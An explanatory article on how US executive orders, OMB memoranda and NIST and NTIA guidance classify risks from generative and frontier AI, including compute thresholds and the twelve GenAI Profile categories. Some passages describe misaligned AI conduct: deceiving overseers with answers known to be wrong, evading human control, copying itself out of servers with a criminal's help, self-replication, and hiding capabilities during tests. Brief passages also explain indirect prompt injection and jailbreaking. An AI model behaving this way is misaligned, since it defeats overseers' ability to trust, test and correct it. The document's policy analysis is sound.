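# How the United States government classifies the risks of generative and frontier AI

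## What federal AI risk categories are and who writes them

Federal AI risk categories are the classes the United States government uses to sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems, their uses and the harms that may result. They appear in executive orders, budget office memoranda, technical guidance, national security directives and reports written for Congress. No single list governs the others. Between 2023 and December 2026, two presidents and several agencies wrote their own lists for different purposes, often using different terms for the same thing.

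Much of this work responds to generative AI, which produces text, images, audio, video or code, and to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of these systems are foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The legal definition of AI, in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter, is far wider. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives humans set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments. This includes both spam filters and frontier models, so the definition alone doesn't distinguish them by risk. A National Institutes of Health notice, *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), confirmed that agencies still rely on this definition after the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026)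 changed the official name of AI.

### What hangs on a category

People argue about what a risk category covers because it usually carries duties. In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, told agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, which can include AI used in federal hiring. His memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is usually called M-25-21. An agency with a high-impact use must test the system before deployment, complete an impact assessment and monitor for harmful effects afterwards. It must also report each such use individually, under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026). The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing if complying would raise the overall risk or block critical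 operations. Agencies can skip these safeguards without a waiver for uses that are not high-impact.

On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised departments that much of their hiring software falls outside the high-impact category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM listed four uses that are not high-impact in most instances: creating job announcements, evaluating applicants, reviewing files before an offer and analyzing hiring metrics. OMB presumes that AI behind federal employment decisions is high-impact, but OPM relied on the part of OMB's definition that requires the AI's output to serve as "a principal basis" for the decision. OPM argued that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the AI's work, the official's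 review justifies the decision.

Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, defended the memo as a correction for agencies that had been too cautious. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluations. Anex-Ries pointed out that a tool that assesses candidates and recommends some of them will strongly influence who gets the job, and that agencies may now use it without the safeguards. The objection has force because Vought had written that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and OPM's exemption holds only while officials check the AI's reasoning. If officials read only the summary, the same software would be high-impact by OPM's own logic.

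### Four things to sort by

Federal schemes differ in what they classify, and some classify models by capability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created a class of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. One such task is helping a non-expert build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. A model belongs to the class even if nobody has ever used it for such a task.

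OMB instead classifies AI as high-impact based on how it is used, so the same chatbot is high-impact when it settles benefit claims but not when it drafts a press release.

A scheme can also sort risks by the kind of harm, regardless of the model or use that causes it. In the standard example, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grouped harms by whether they affect people, organizations or ecosystems.

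Finally, a scheme can sort risks by how a system fails. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that sorts attacks on AI systems by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft covers only deliberate attacks, while the Department of Homeland Security's classification of infrastructure failures also includes design faults.

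Sorting by capability lets a government act before anyone has done harm, but it requires good tests of the models. Sorting by use needs no such tests and suits a government that is mainly regulating itself, but it places no demands on the developer of a dangerous model unless an agency deploys the model for something sensitive. A list of harms is the easiest to agree on but the hardest to enforce, because it sets no limit that a company or agency could violate. Sorting by how systems fail helps engineers most, because each failure suggests a repair.

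### Misuse, misalignment, accident and structural risk

Researchers outside government more often ask what causes the harm. For years they used two categories, misuse and accident. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, and accident as harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought these categories left out a great deal because both direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person misuses the tool or the machine malfunctions.

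Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterexample was the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. On one reading, which historians still dispute, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested that AI might put similar pressure on nuclear deterrence if better tracking of submarines and missiles made states fear for their ability to retaliate and so tempted them to strike early. They called this structural risk. A risk is structural when changing one person's or one system's behavior would not have made much difference, because the cause lies in the incentives and competition around the technology. Job losses and monopoly can arise the same way.

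"Accident" still covered both a system that errs and a system that acts against the people who built it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates the two. In a mistake, the AI causes harm without knowing that it will. For example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for instance by giving answers that convince its human overseers but that it knows are wrong. The paper uses "know" very loosely, so even a bias absorbed in training counts as knowledge. The narrower sense of "accident" covers only mistakes, not misalignment.

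Misalignment is also the usual cause of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups risks more broadly into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

The finer division is useful mainly because the risks have different remedies. Developers can limit misuse by restricting who can use a model and monitoring how they use it. Misalignment calls for better oversight during training and, in case that fails, safeguards that treat the model as an untrusted insider. Ordinary testing can prevent many accidents. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which no developer can create alone, so Shah and colleagues left these risks out of their technical plan. A government scheme that covers only misuse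 will therefore tend to produce little besides access controls.

Real events do not fit neatly into these categories, and Shah and colleagues warned that their own categories overlap and leave some risks out. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's servers. The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018 looked like a simple accident until investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recounted that engineers had switched off the emergency brake, partly because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

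Negligence of that sort doesn't clearly fit any one category. A commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, placed it between accident and misuse, because nobody intends the disaster but somebody's carelessness allows it. Rohin Shah replied that calling something an "accident" need not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The point matters to governments because laws can address companies' carelessness.

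### Who writes the categories, and with what force

A category's legal force depends on the kind of document that contains it. A statute, which Congress passes, has the most force because it can bind companies as well as agencies and a new president cannot revoke it.

Only the president can issue an executive order. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, an order has the force of law if it rests on a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president. It cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and any later president can revoke it. The Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) traces a rule on what federal contractors must tell workers about unions. George H. W. Bush issued it in 1992, Clinton reversed it in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Executive Order 14110 lasted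 fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The Congressional Research Service notes that no general rule requires a president to use one type of directive for a given task. A national security memorandum can therefore bind agencies as firmly as an executive order.

OMB memoranda rank below executive orders. They tell agencies how to operate and create no rights or obligations for the public, so a citizen cannot sue an agency under M-25-21 for skipping a test. They affect companies indirectly, as suppliers. But they can survive a change of president better than an order does, because Congress may have required them. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the Biden administration's version, rested on Executive Order 14110 and on two statutes, which remained in force after the order was revoked. Vought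 rescinded that memorandum and replaced it in the same document, because the AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to have one. The Trump administration could rewrite the categories but not drop the subject, and agencies must keep filing compliance plans every two years until 2036.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law unless a contract or some other rule has made it compulsory. Strictly speaking, a new president has nothing to revoke, but can have NIST rewrite the guidance.

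Reports by congressional committees or by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, have no legal force. Their categories gain legal force if a member writes them into a bill that becomes law.

Besides OMB, a few agencies write most of the categories. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, has long set technical standards and methods of measurement. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) works to protect critical infrastructure such as power, water and hospitals, largely through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it helps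 judge what AI models can do in a cyberattack. The categories also differ between civilian and national security uses. For example, M-25-21 does not apply to AI inside national security systems.

### The AI Risk Management Framework of 2023

Most of these bodies started from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Congress directed NIST to write the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023 after workshops and two public drafts. It applies to every sector and every kind of AI. NIST defined risk as engineers ordinarily do, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be.

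The framework groups harms under three headings. Harm to people covers damage to a person's rights, safety or economic opportunity, discrimination against groups, and damage to democratic participation or access to education. Harm to organizations covers disrupted operations, security breaches, and loss of money or reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes disruption of global financial systems and supply chains as well as damage to natural resources, according to the summary in JD Supra's *NIST Releases New AI Risk Management Framework*. The headings don't depend on the cause, so a collapse in the payments system is harm to an ecosystem whether a hacker, a bug or a misaligned model caused it.

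NIST set seven characteristics of trustworthy AI to address these harms. A system should be "valid and reliable", which means that it does its intended job accurately and consistently. It should also be safe, which means that it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and secure enough to withstand attacks and recover from them. Someone should be accountable for it, and the people it affects should be able to learn about its design and outputs. Users and overseers should be able to understand how it works and what its results mean. Finally, it should protect privacy and be fair, which includes limiting harmful bias.

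Validity and reliability are the base for the other characteristics, since a system that gives wrong answers is of little use even if it is private and transparent. NIST acknowledged that the characteristics can conflict, as when protecting privacy reduces accuracy, and left each organization to resolve such conflicts in its own setting.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) details the framework's four core functions. Suppose a bank wants software to screen loan applications. Under "govern", it decides who is accountable for the software, how much risk to accept and how it would retire the system. Under "map", it records what the software is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong, then makes an initial decision on whether to proceed. Under "measure", it tests the software before and during use, including for errors and bias, and records any risks it cannot measure. Under "manage", it ranks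 the risks, treats the worst and prepares to respond to failures. NIST did not intend the functions as a checklist. Governing continues throughout the process, and most users would start the other three functions with mapping.

Accidents and unfair outcomes fit this design well, and misuse falls under security. NIST comes closest to addressing misalignment when it advises that people should be able to shut down, modify or intervene in a system that departs from its expected behavior. That advice applies equally to ordinary malfunctions and to deceptive models.

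NIST's voluntary framework recommends that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage those risks. But NIST did not define a catastrophic risk or provide a test for one, and it expressly declined to say how much risk is tolerable. The developer decides whether the condition applies to its own model. NIST is now revising the framework under instructions in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023).

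## Executive Order 14110: dual-use foundation models defined by dangerous capabilities

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023 went further than NIST's voluntary framework by requiring the makers of a class of models, which it called "dual-use foundation models", to report to the government. The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

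### The definition, clause by clause

A model had to meet every part of the definition to count as a dual-use foundation model. It had to be "trained on broad data", which excludes a chess engine or a program trained only on X-rays. It also had to be a model that "generally uses self-supervision", learning by predicting missing pieces of its data, such as the next word in a sentence, without people labelling the examples first. The word "generally" probably meant that a developer could not escape the definition by adding some labelled data.

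The model also needed "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. The administration gave no exact figure, but the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, took the minimum to be 10 billion. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that the order commissioned, NTIA conceded that many highly capable models were smaller than this. Better training methods were also letting small models match older, larger ones, so the size requirement, though the easiest part of the definition to check, became outdated fastest.

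The definition also requires a model to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts", which excludes a very large model that does only one job, such as forecasting the weather.

The last clause of the definition requires the model to perform at a "high" level on tasks that create a "serious risk" to the country's security, its economy, or the health or safety of the public. A model also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The administration did not define "high", "serious" or "easily". The modification wording matters because of fine-tuning, in which a user trains a finished model a little further on new data. NTIA noted that this takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. A developer who kept weapons chemistry out of the training data could therefore still have a dual-use model if a customer could easily add it back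 by fine-tuning.

The definition covers a model even if its developer supplies it with technical safeguards against dangerous use. If a company trains a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, the order still classifies the chatbot by how well it could answer if it did not refuse. This rule is sensible because users get around refusals by rewording their requests, and anyone who obtains a model's weights (its parameters) can often remove the refusals.

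### Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control

The administration introduced its three examples of dangerous capability with the words "such as by", so a model could also qualify through some other task. For instance, a model that could reliably disrupt payment systems might qualify as a risk to national economic security.

The CBRN example covers models "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use such a weapon. Help with any one of those stages could be enough. The example does not cover help for experts, so a model that only made trained virologists faster would have to qualify under the general wording. Search engines and textbooks also lower the barrier, but the order did not specify whether testers should compare a novice using the model with one who has those sources or one who has nothing.

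In the cyber example, the model enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. It must work against "a wide range of potential targets", so a tool that works against only one product does not fit the example.

The last example, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", is the hardest to interpret because the order does not specify who or what does the evading. The example describes misalignment that leads to loss of control if the model does the evading, but misuse if a person uses the model to hide something from auditors or police.

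NTIA's *Glossary* took evasion of human control to mean evasion by the model itself. NTIA called the danger "as-yet speculative" and declined to discuss it at length, saying that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. That judgment was about the agents of 2024, and developers were working hard to remove the limitation it relied on. Even so, the administration had put evasion of human control in the same definition as nuclear weapons, which gave it far more prominence than NIST's framework had.

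### The computing threshold

A company cannot determine from the definition whether a model it has not yet trained will qualify. The Biden Administration therefore ordered the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until then, companies had to report any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

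A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations for a language model:

training operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running one token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

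6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is 10 percent below the reporting threshold, so the company does not have to report. If it used 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26 operations, and the company would have to report.

This calculation does not include the model's skill at chemistry or hacking. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same 15 trillion tokens needs 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold. It is big enough to meet the definition and could in principle have every dangerous capability on the list, but the interim threshold would not have covered it. The total also depends on the model's design, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 9 × 10^24.

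The biological threshold, by contrast, included models that fall outside the definition. A model with 5 billion parameters crosses 10^23 operations after training on about 3.3 trillion tokens of genetic data. It is too small to meet the definition and its data is hardly broad, but the interim conditions covered "any model" above the threshold.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, whatever they used it for. The rule covered clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, housed in one datacenter and connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical maximum, so it would take about a month.

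The administration applied the same figures to foreign customers of American cloud companies. It ordered Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until Commerce chose its own test, a model counted as having that potential if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the threshold.

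### What companies had to report

The reporting duty was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defense. Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws by acting as an adversary would.

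NIST was to write guidance on those tests. In the meantime, companies had to include any results they already had on four subjects:

- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring or using biological weapons
- discovery of software flaws and ways to exploit them
- use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could replicate or spread itself

Self-replication does not appear in the definition itself, and it is much closer to loss of control than to misuse. The reporting provision only required companies to disclose information. It did not require them to fix what their testers found, and they did not need permission to train or release a model. A company could have reported that its model helped novices with biological weapons and released it the next day without breaching the provision.

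On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. Its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Because of the law it relied on, the Bureau had to present AI safety as a question of military supply. It argued that makers of weapons, sensors and security software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable, whether an enemy could tamper with them and whether American firms would produce enough of them. The Bureau also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

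Under the proposal, companies would notify the Bureau every quarter of any qualifying activity planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that no longer qualified would have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. The proposal included the order's full definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the reporting requirement depended only on computing power.

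| Trigger | Interim conditions, October 2023 | Commerce proposal, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, one datacenter, links over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, links over 300 gigabits per second, no single-datacenter condition |

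Chips usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in one combined step, which the Bureau counted as two operations. Counting it as one would have let a company train a model with almost twice the threshold amount of computation without reporting it.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that 10^26 operations was more than had been used to train "all or virtually all models in use". In 2024, the threshold therefore applied mostly to models that companies had yet to build.

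### Harms outside the definition

Biden's order also covers many risks beyond weapons and hacking. Its opening paragraph warns that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, push workers out of jobs, stifle competition and threaten national security. Later passages add intrusive surveillance at work, loss of privacy, and mistakes in fields such as healthcare, lending and housing.

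Only the national security concerns shaped the definition. The others mostly don't fit it, because it depends on tasks that are dangerous when a model does them well. Discrimination usually arises when a model does an ordinary task, such as ranking job applicants, badly or unfairly. Mass job losses would be a structural risk, and could follow from models doing harmless work very well. Disinformation comes closer to fitting, because a model that excelled at it might threaten security and the definition's list of examples is not exhaustive. But the administration named it neither in the definition nor among the four subjects for interim test results.

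The order dealt with these harms through measures that did not depend on whether a model was dual-use. The administration promised to enforce existing consumer protection law, set principles for the government's own use of AI, and asked the Commerce Department to study ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content. A bank could still break the law by using biased lending software, even if the software was far too small to meet the dual-use definition.

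Separately from the definition, the order also addressed biological weapons through purchases of the physical materials needed to make them. It called for a framework to encourage companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen purchases for dangerous sequences. Agencies that fund life-science research were then to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Screening could work regardless of which AI model, if any, the buyer had used.

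### Open weights and the marginal-risk test

The administration asked NTIA what to do about dual-use models whose developers publish the weights. Publication makes a model much harder to control, because users can remove its safeguards, run it unmonitored on their own machines, and share copies after the developer withdraws it. Publication also lets universities and small firms study and improve models they could not afford to train, and lets hospitals or banks use AI without sending their data to another company.

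NTIA received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. It judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what already exists. NTIA counted a risk only if it was greater for dual-use models with public weights than for those with private weights, and greater than the risk from smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines. For any proposal to restrict publication, the risk also had to exceed that from models whose weights were already public, since nobody can recall those weights.

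NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than information already on the internet. It added that a weapon-maker also needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill. But it warned that this might change with models that have much better multi-step reasoning or specialized training data. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought that phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords, might be the largest near-term problem. These findings describe the models of mid-2024, and the government's view of cyber risk in particular had changed greatly by the time of Executive Order 14409 in 2026.

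NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, or accepting or promoting them, and it chose monitoring. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends that the government not restrict open weights "at this time", but collect evidence, judge it against benchmarks and keep the option of restricting certain classes of model later. One of NTIA's proposed warning signs was the ability of the best closed models, because open models tend to catch up within months or years.

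The marginal-risk test stops a government from singling out open models for dangers that any search engine also poses. But because the test compares each new model with those already released, a series of small increases in danger may never justify a restriction, even when the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first. NTIA saw part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. It also admitted that strong enough evidence for a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was released, when restricting it would achieve little. The best answer in the report is to monitor closed models, but this works only if the government sees their test results early, and the order's reporting duty was the main way to get them.

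### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The order also called for NIST guidelines on testing and managing dual-use models. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, released a first draft of NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The draft adopted the order's definition but covered only deliberate misuse, leaving out bias, discrimination and hallucination (models making things up).

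The draft advises a developer to start with threat profiles, each of which names a capability, a type of attacker and a malicious task. A profile might describe a small group without scientific training that wants help making a toxin. The developer estimates how much harm the group could do with the model, and how much the model would add to the tools the group already has. Before training a new model, the developer predicts its abilities by comparing it with existing models. The developer also decides in advance what level of risk it will not accept, and plans its safeguards and defenses against theft accordingly. Later steps cover testing, release, monitoring and public disclosure. The guidance was voluntary, and each company chose its own risk limit.

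NIST's drafts changed the meaning of the order's third example, evasion of human control. The first draft instead listed among the possible misuses that a model could "aid deception and obfuscation", which treats the model as a tool for a person who deceives. The second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dropped deception from the introduction's list of misuses, though a footnote still quoted the full definition. Another footnote excluded accidental harms to public safety. As a result, guidance written for models that might escape human control offered almost nothing to a developer whose model did so without a malicious user.

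The second draft was more thorough in other respects. NIST adopted the marginal-risk approach, added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, and described what cloud providers, app stores and others could do. It also kept sexual abuse imagery of children and non-consensual intimate images of real people among the misuses it covered. These grave harms, which models were already causing, have little in common with the national-scale dangers in the order's examples.

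NIST seems never to have finalized the guidance. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* gives 15 March 2025 as the deadline for public comments on the second draft, nearly two months after the order behind it was revoked. NIST's list of current drafts, updated on 2 March 2026, still includes both versions. This is weak evidence, because the list also keeps some drafts that NIST later finalized, but no final version of AI 800-1 has been found.

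### Arguments over compute and capability

Critics disputed both the order's count of operations and its definition by capability. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticized the use of computing thresholds. Some of the best evidence against such thresholds comes from the government's own documents. NIST wrote that computing power and model size can be useful rough guides, but that they have limited precision and an uncertain relationship to any particular risk. NTIA's observation about small models catching up with large ones also supports the critics' case. A developer can also improve a model by using better data, or by letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, without necessarily raising the training total above the threshold.

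The main argument for counting operations is that a company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it begins. The company can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model, and by then someone may have stolen the weights. The count is also hard to dispute and easy to check. The reporting burden was limited, since the Bureau expected at most 15 companies to qualify and estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year in total. The threshold was a reasonable way to choose which companies to question first, but a poor way to decide which could safely be exempted.

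Commerce could have updated the threshold, and was expected to under both the order and the proposed rule. But two trends push the threshold in opposite directions, and no single number can track both. As computing gets cheaper, more companies cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. The Bureau had this in mind when it said that updates might limit the number of companies affected. As training gets more efficient, however, a given dangerous ability needs fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

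Defining models by capability avoids that problem and addresses the danger directly, but it depends on tests that NIST considered immature. A model may do well on one task but badly on another that looks similar. Inexpensive tests may suggest a dangerous ability that disappears under realistic conditions. Even a real ability may not lead to harm, because an attacker may still lack materials or equipment, or may already have better tools. Few companies employ weapons experts, and some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous or unethical, for example if they require someone to make a volatile substance.

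NIST still advised developers to measure capabilities by combining forecasts, tests and outside expertise, and to be open about the uncertainty. This is reasonable for weapons and hacking, where a good tester can usually find out what a model can do. It is less convincing for evasion of human control, because a model skilled at deceiving its overseers might also hide that skill during a test. The order also relied on results from the company that built the model.

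Vague words such as "serious" and "easily" are less of a problem than they seem because regulators and courts often make broad legal terms more precise over time. In the meantime, the number of operations used to train a model determined when companies had to report. But the order was revoked before regulators and courts could clarify its terms.

### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden directives. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

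The revocation ended the president's instruction to collect reports. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, shows that Commerce's rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, and Commerce did not finish it before Biden left office. Companies therefore never came under a permanent duty to report. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a president could order similar reports again as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

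Work that agencies had already published remained available after the revocation, including NTIA's report and the NIST guidance on generative AI that the order had commissioned. The revocation also did not cancel the national security memorandum of October 2024, a separate directive that the order had called for.

The figure of 10^26 operations also remained in use after the order ended. In 2025, California's legislature used it to define a frontier model in the state's AI safety law, which, unlike the Commerce proposal, took effect. When the federal government next defined a class of dangerous models, in Executive Order 14409 of 2026, it used a classified threshold for cyber capability instead.

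## The NIST Generative AI Profile: twelve categories of risk

Executive Order 14110 also required NIST to write a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published it on 26 July 2024 as NIST AI 600-1, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, and it remains in place although the order is no longer in force. A profile adapts the general framework to one setting or technology. This one is voluntary and is for organizations in any industry that build or use generative AI.

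NIST (2023) announced a public working group on generative AI four months before Biden signed the order. The group met in an online workspace and had 2,500 members by April 2024, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication. NIST limited its work to governance, testing before release, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (establishing where a text or image came from and who has altered it). NIST planned to combine the group's work with answers to a public request for information, according to its *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*.

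NIST published a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024 and took comments until 2 June. The draft suggested 400 ways to manage the risks. The final version lists 12 risks and "just over 200 actions" to manage them, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* (2024).

### Which risks qualified

The Profile includes only risks that are "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI. Made-up court cases count as unique because AI that only classifies text, such as a spam filter, cannot invent them. Criminals wrote phishing emails before chatbots existed, but chatbots let them write faster, so phishing counts as exacerbated. The condition excludes few risks, because generative AI can somewhat worsen almost any harm that involves text, pictures or code.

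NIST also limited the profile to risks with an existing evidence base, leaving out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". It said later updates might include more risks.

NIST used the order's definition of generative AI, which covers models that imitate the structure and characteristics of their input data to produce synthetic content. In a footnote, it also quoted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but left out the clause about dangerous tasks, so the quoted version would cover any large general-purpose model.

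### The twelve categories

NIST listed its categories alphabetically, but they are easier to follow in groups. "CBRN information or capabilities" covers the risk that generative AI will make it easier to get harmful information about CBRN weapons and other dangerous materials, or to design them. Much of this knowledge is public but scattered and technical, and a chatbot might gather and explain it for someone with no scientific training.

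"Information security" covers attacks that use AI and attacks on AI. Generative AI can make hacking easier, for example by finding software flaws and writing code that exploits them. AI systems are also new targets. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and an AI assistant that later retrieves it may follow them. By 2024, security researchers had shown that they could steal private data this way.

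"Confabulation" occurs when a model confidently states false content that may mislead users. Most people call this hallucination, a term that some commenters told NIST made software sound human. It happens because a language model predicts the next word from patterns in its training data, and a likely word is not always a true one. The category includes invented citations and answers that contradict the user's prompt. NIST's example is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

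"Information integrity" concerns the spread of such content. The category covers the risk that generative AI makes it easier to produce and share material that does not separate fact from opinion or fiction, or that could be used in a large disinformation campaign. The person who shares it may or may not intend to deceive. In May 2023, a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon went viral and briefly pushed down the stock market.

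"Dangerous, violent, or hateful content" covers material that incites, threatens or radicalizes people, and advice to harm oneself or break the law. It also covers the difficulty of limiting the public's exposure to hateful speech and stereotypes. For example, a user might get instructions for a crime from a chatbot by rewording a request it had refused, a practice known as jailbreaking.

NIST put child sexual abuse imagery and intimate images of adults made without their consent in a separate category, "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content". A synthetic abuse image can do harm even if it resembles no actual child, because it may take investigators' time away from finding real victims.

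"Data privacy" covers the leakage of personal or sensitive data and its unauthorized use, disclosure or de-anonymization. A model can repeat personal details from its training data, or combine facts from several sources to infer something a person never disclosed. A wrong inference can also harm someone if an employer or insurer acts on it.

The "Intellectual property" category covers plagiarism, exposure of trade secrets, and AI making it easier to copy allegedly copyrighted, trademarked or licensed material without permission. For example, a model might reproduce a passage it memorized from a copyrighted novel during training. NIST wrote "alleged" because courts were still deciding how copyright law applied.

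"Harmful bias or homogenization" covers two problems. Bias includes amplifying historical prejudice and performing worse for some groups or languages. Image generators underrepresented women and racial minorities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges. Homogenization means that outputs become too alike. One cause is training a model on too much AI-generated data, which can make rarer material disappear from its outputs.

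The final definition of "human-AI configuration" is fairly narrow, though the name is vague. It covers interactions in which people treat a system as if it were human, avoid it without good reason, trust it too much or become emotionally entangled with it. A claims officer who stops checking a chatbot's recommendations because they are usually right shows automation bias, which means excessive deference to a machine.

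"Environmental impacts" are harms to ecosystems from the computing power used to train and run models. NIST reported an estimate that training one language model could emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights across the United States. The estimate traces to Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum's *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), which gave a figure of that size for an automated search through many model designs, so it is a poor guide to the emissions from a single training run, in 2019 or now.

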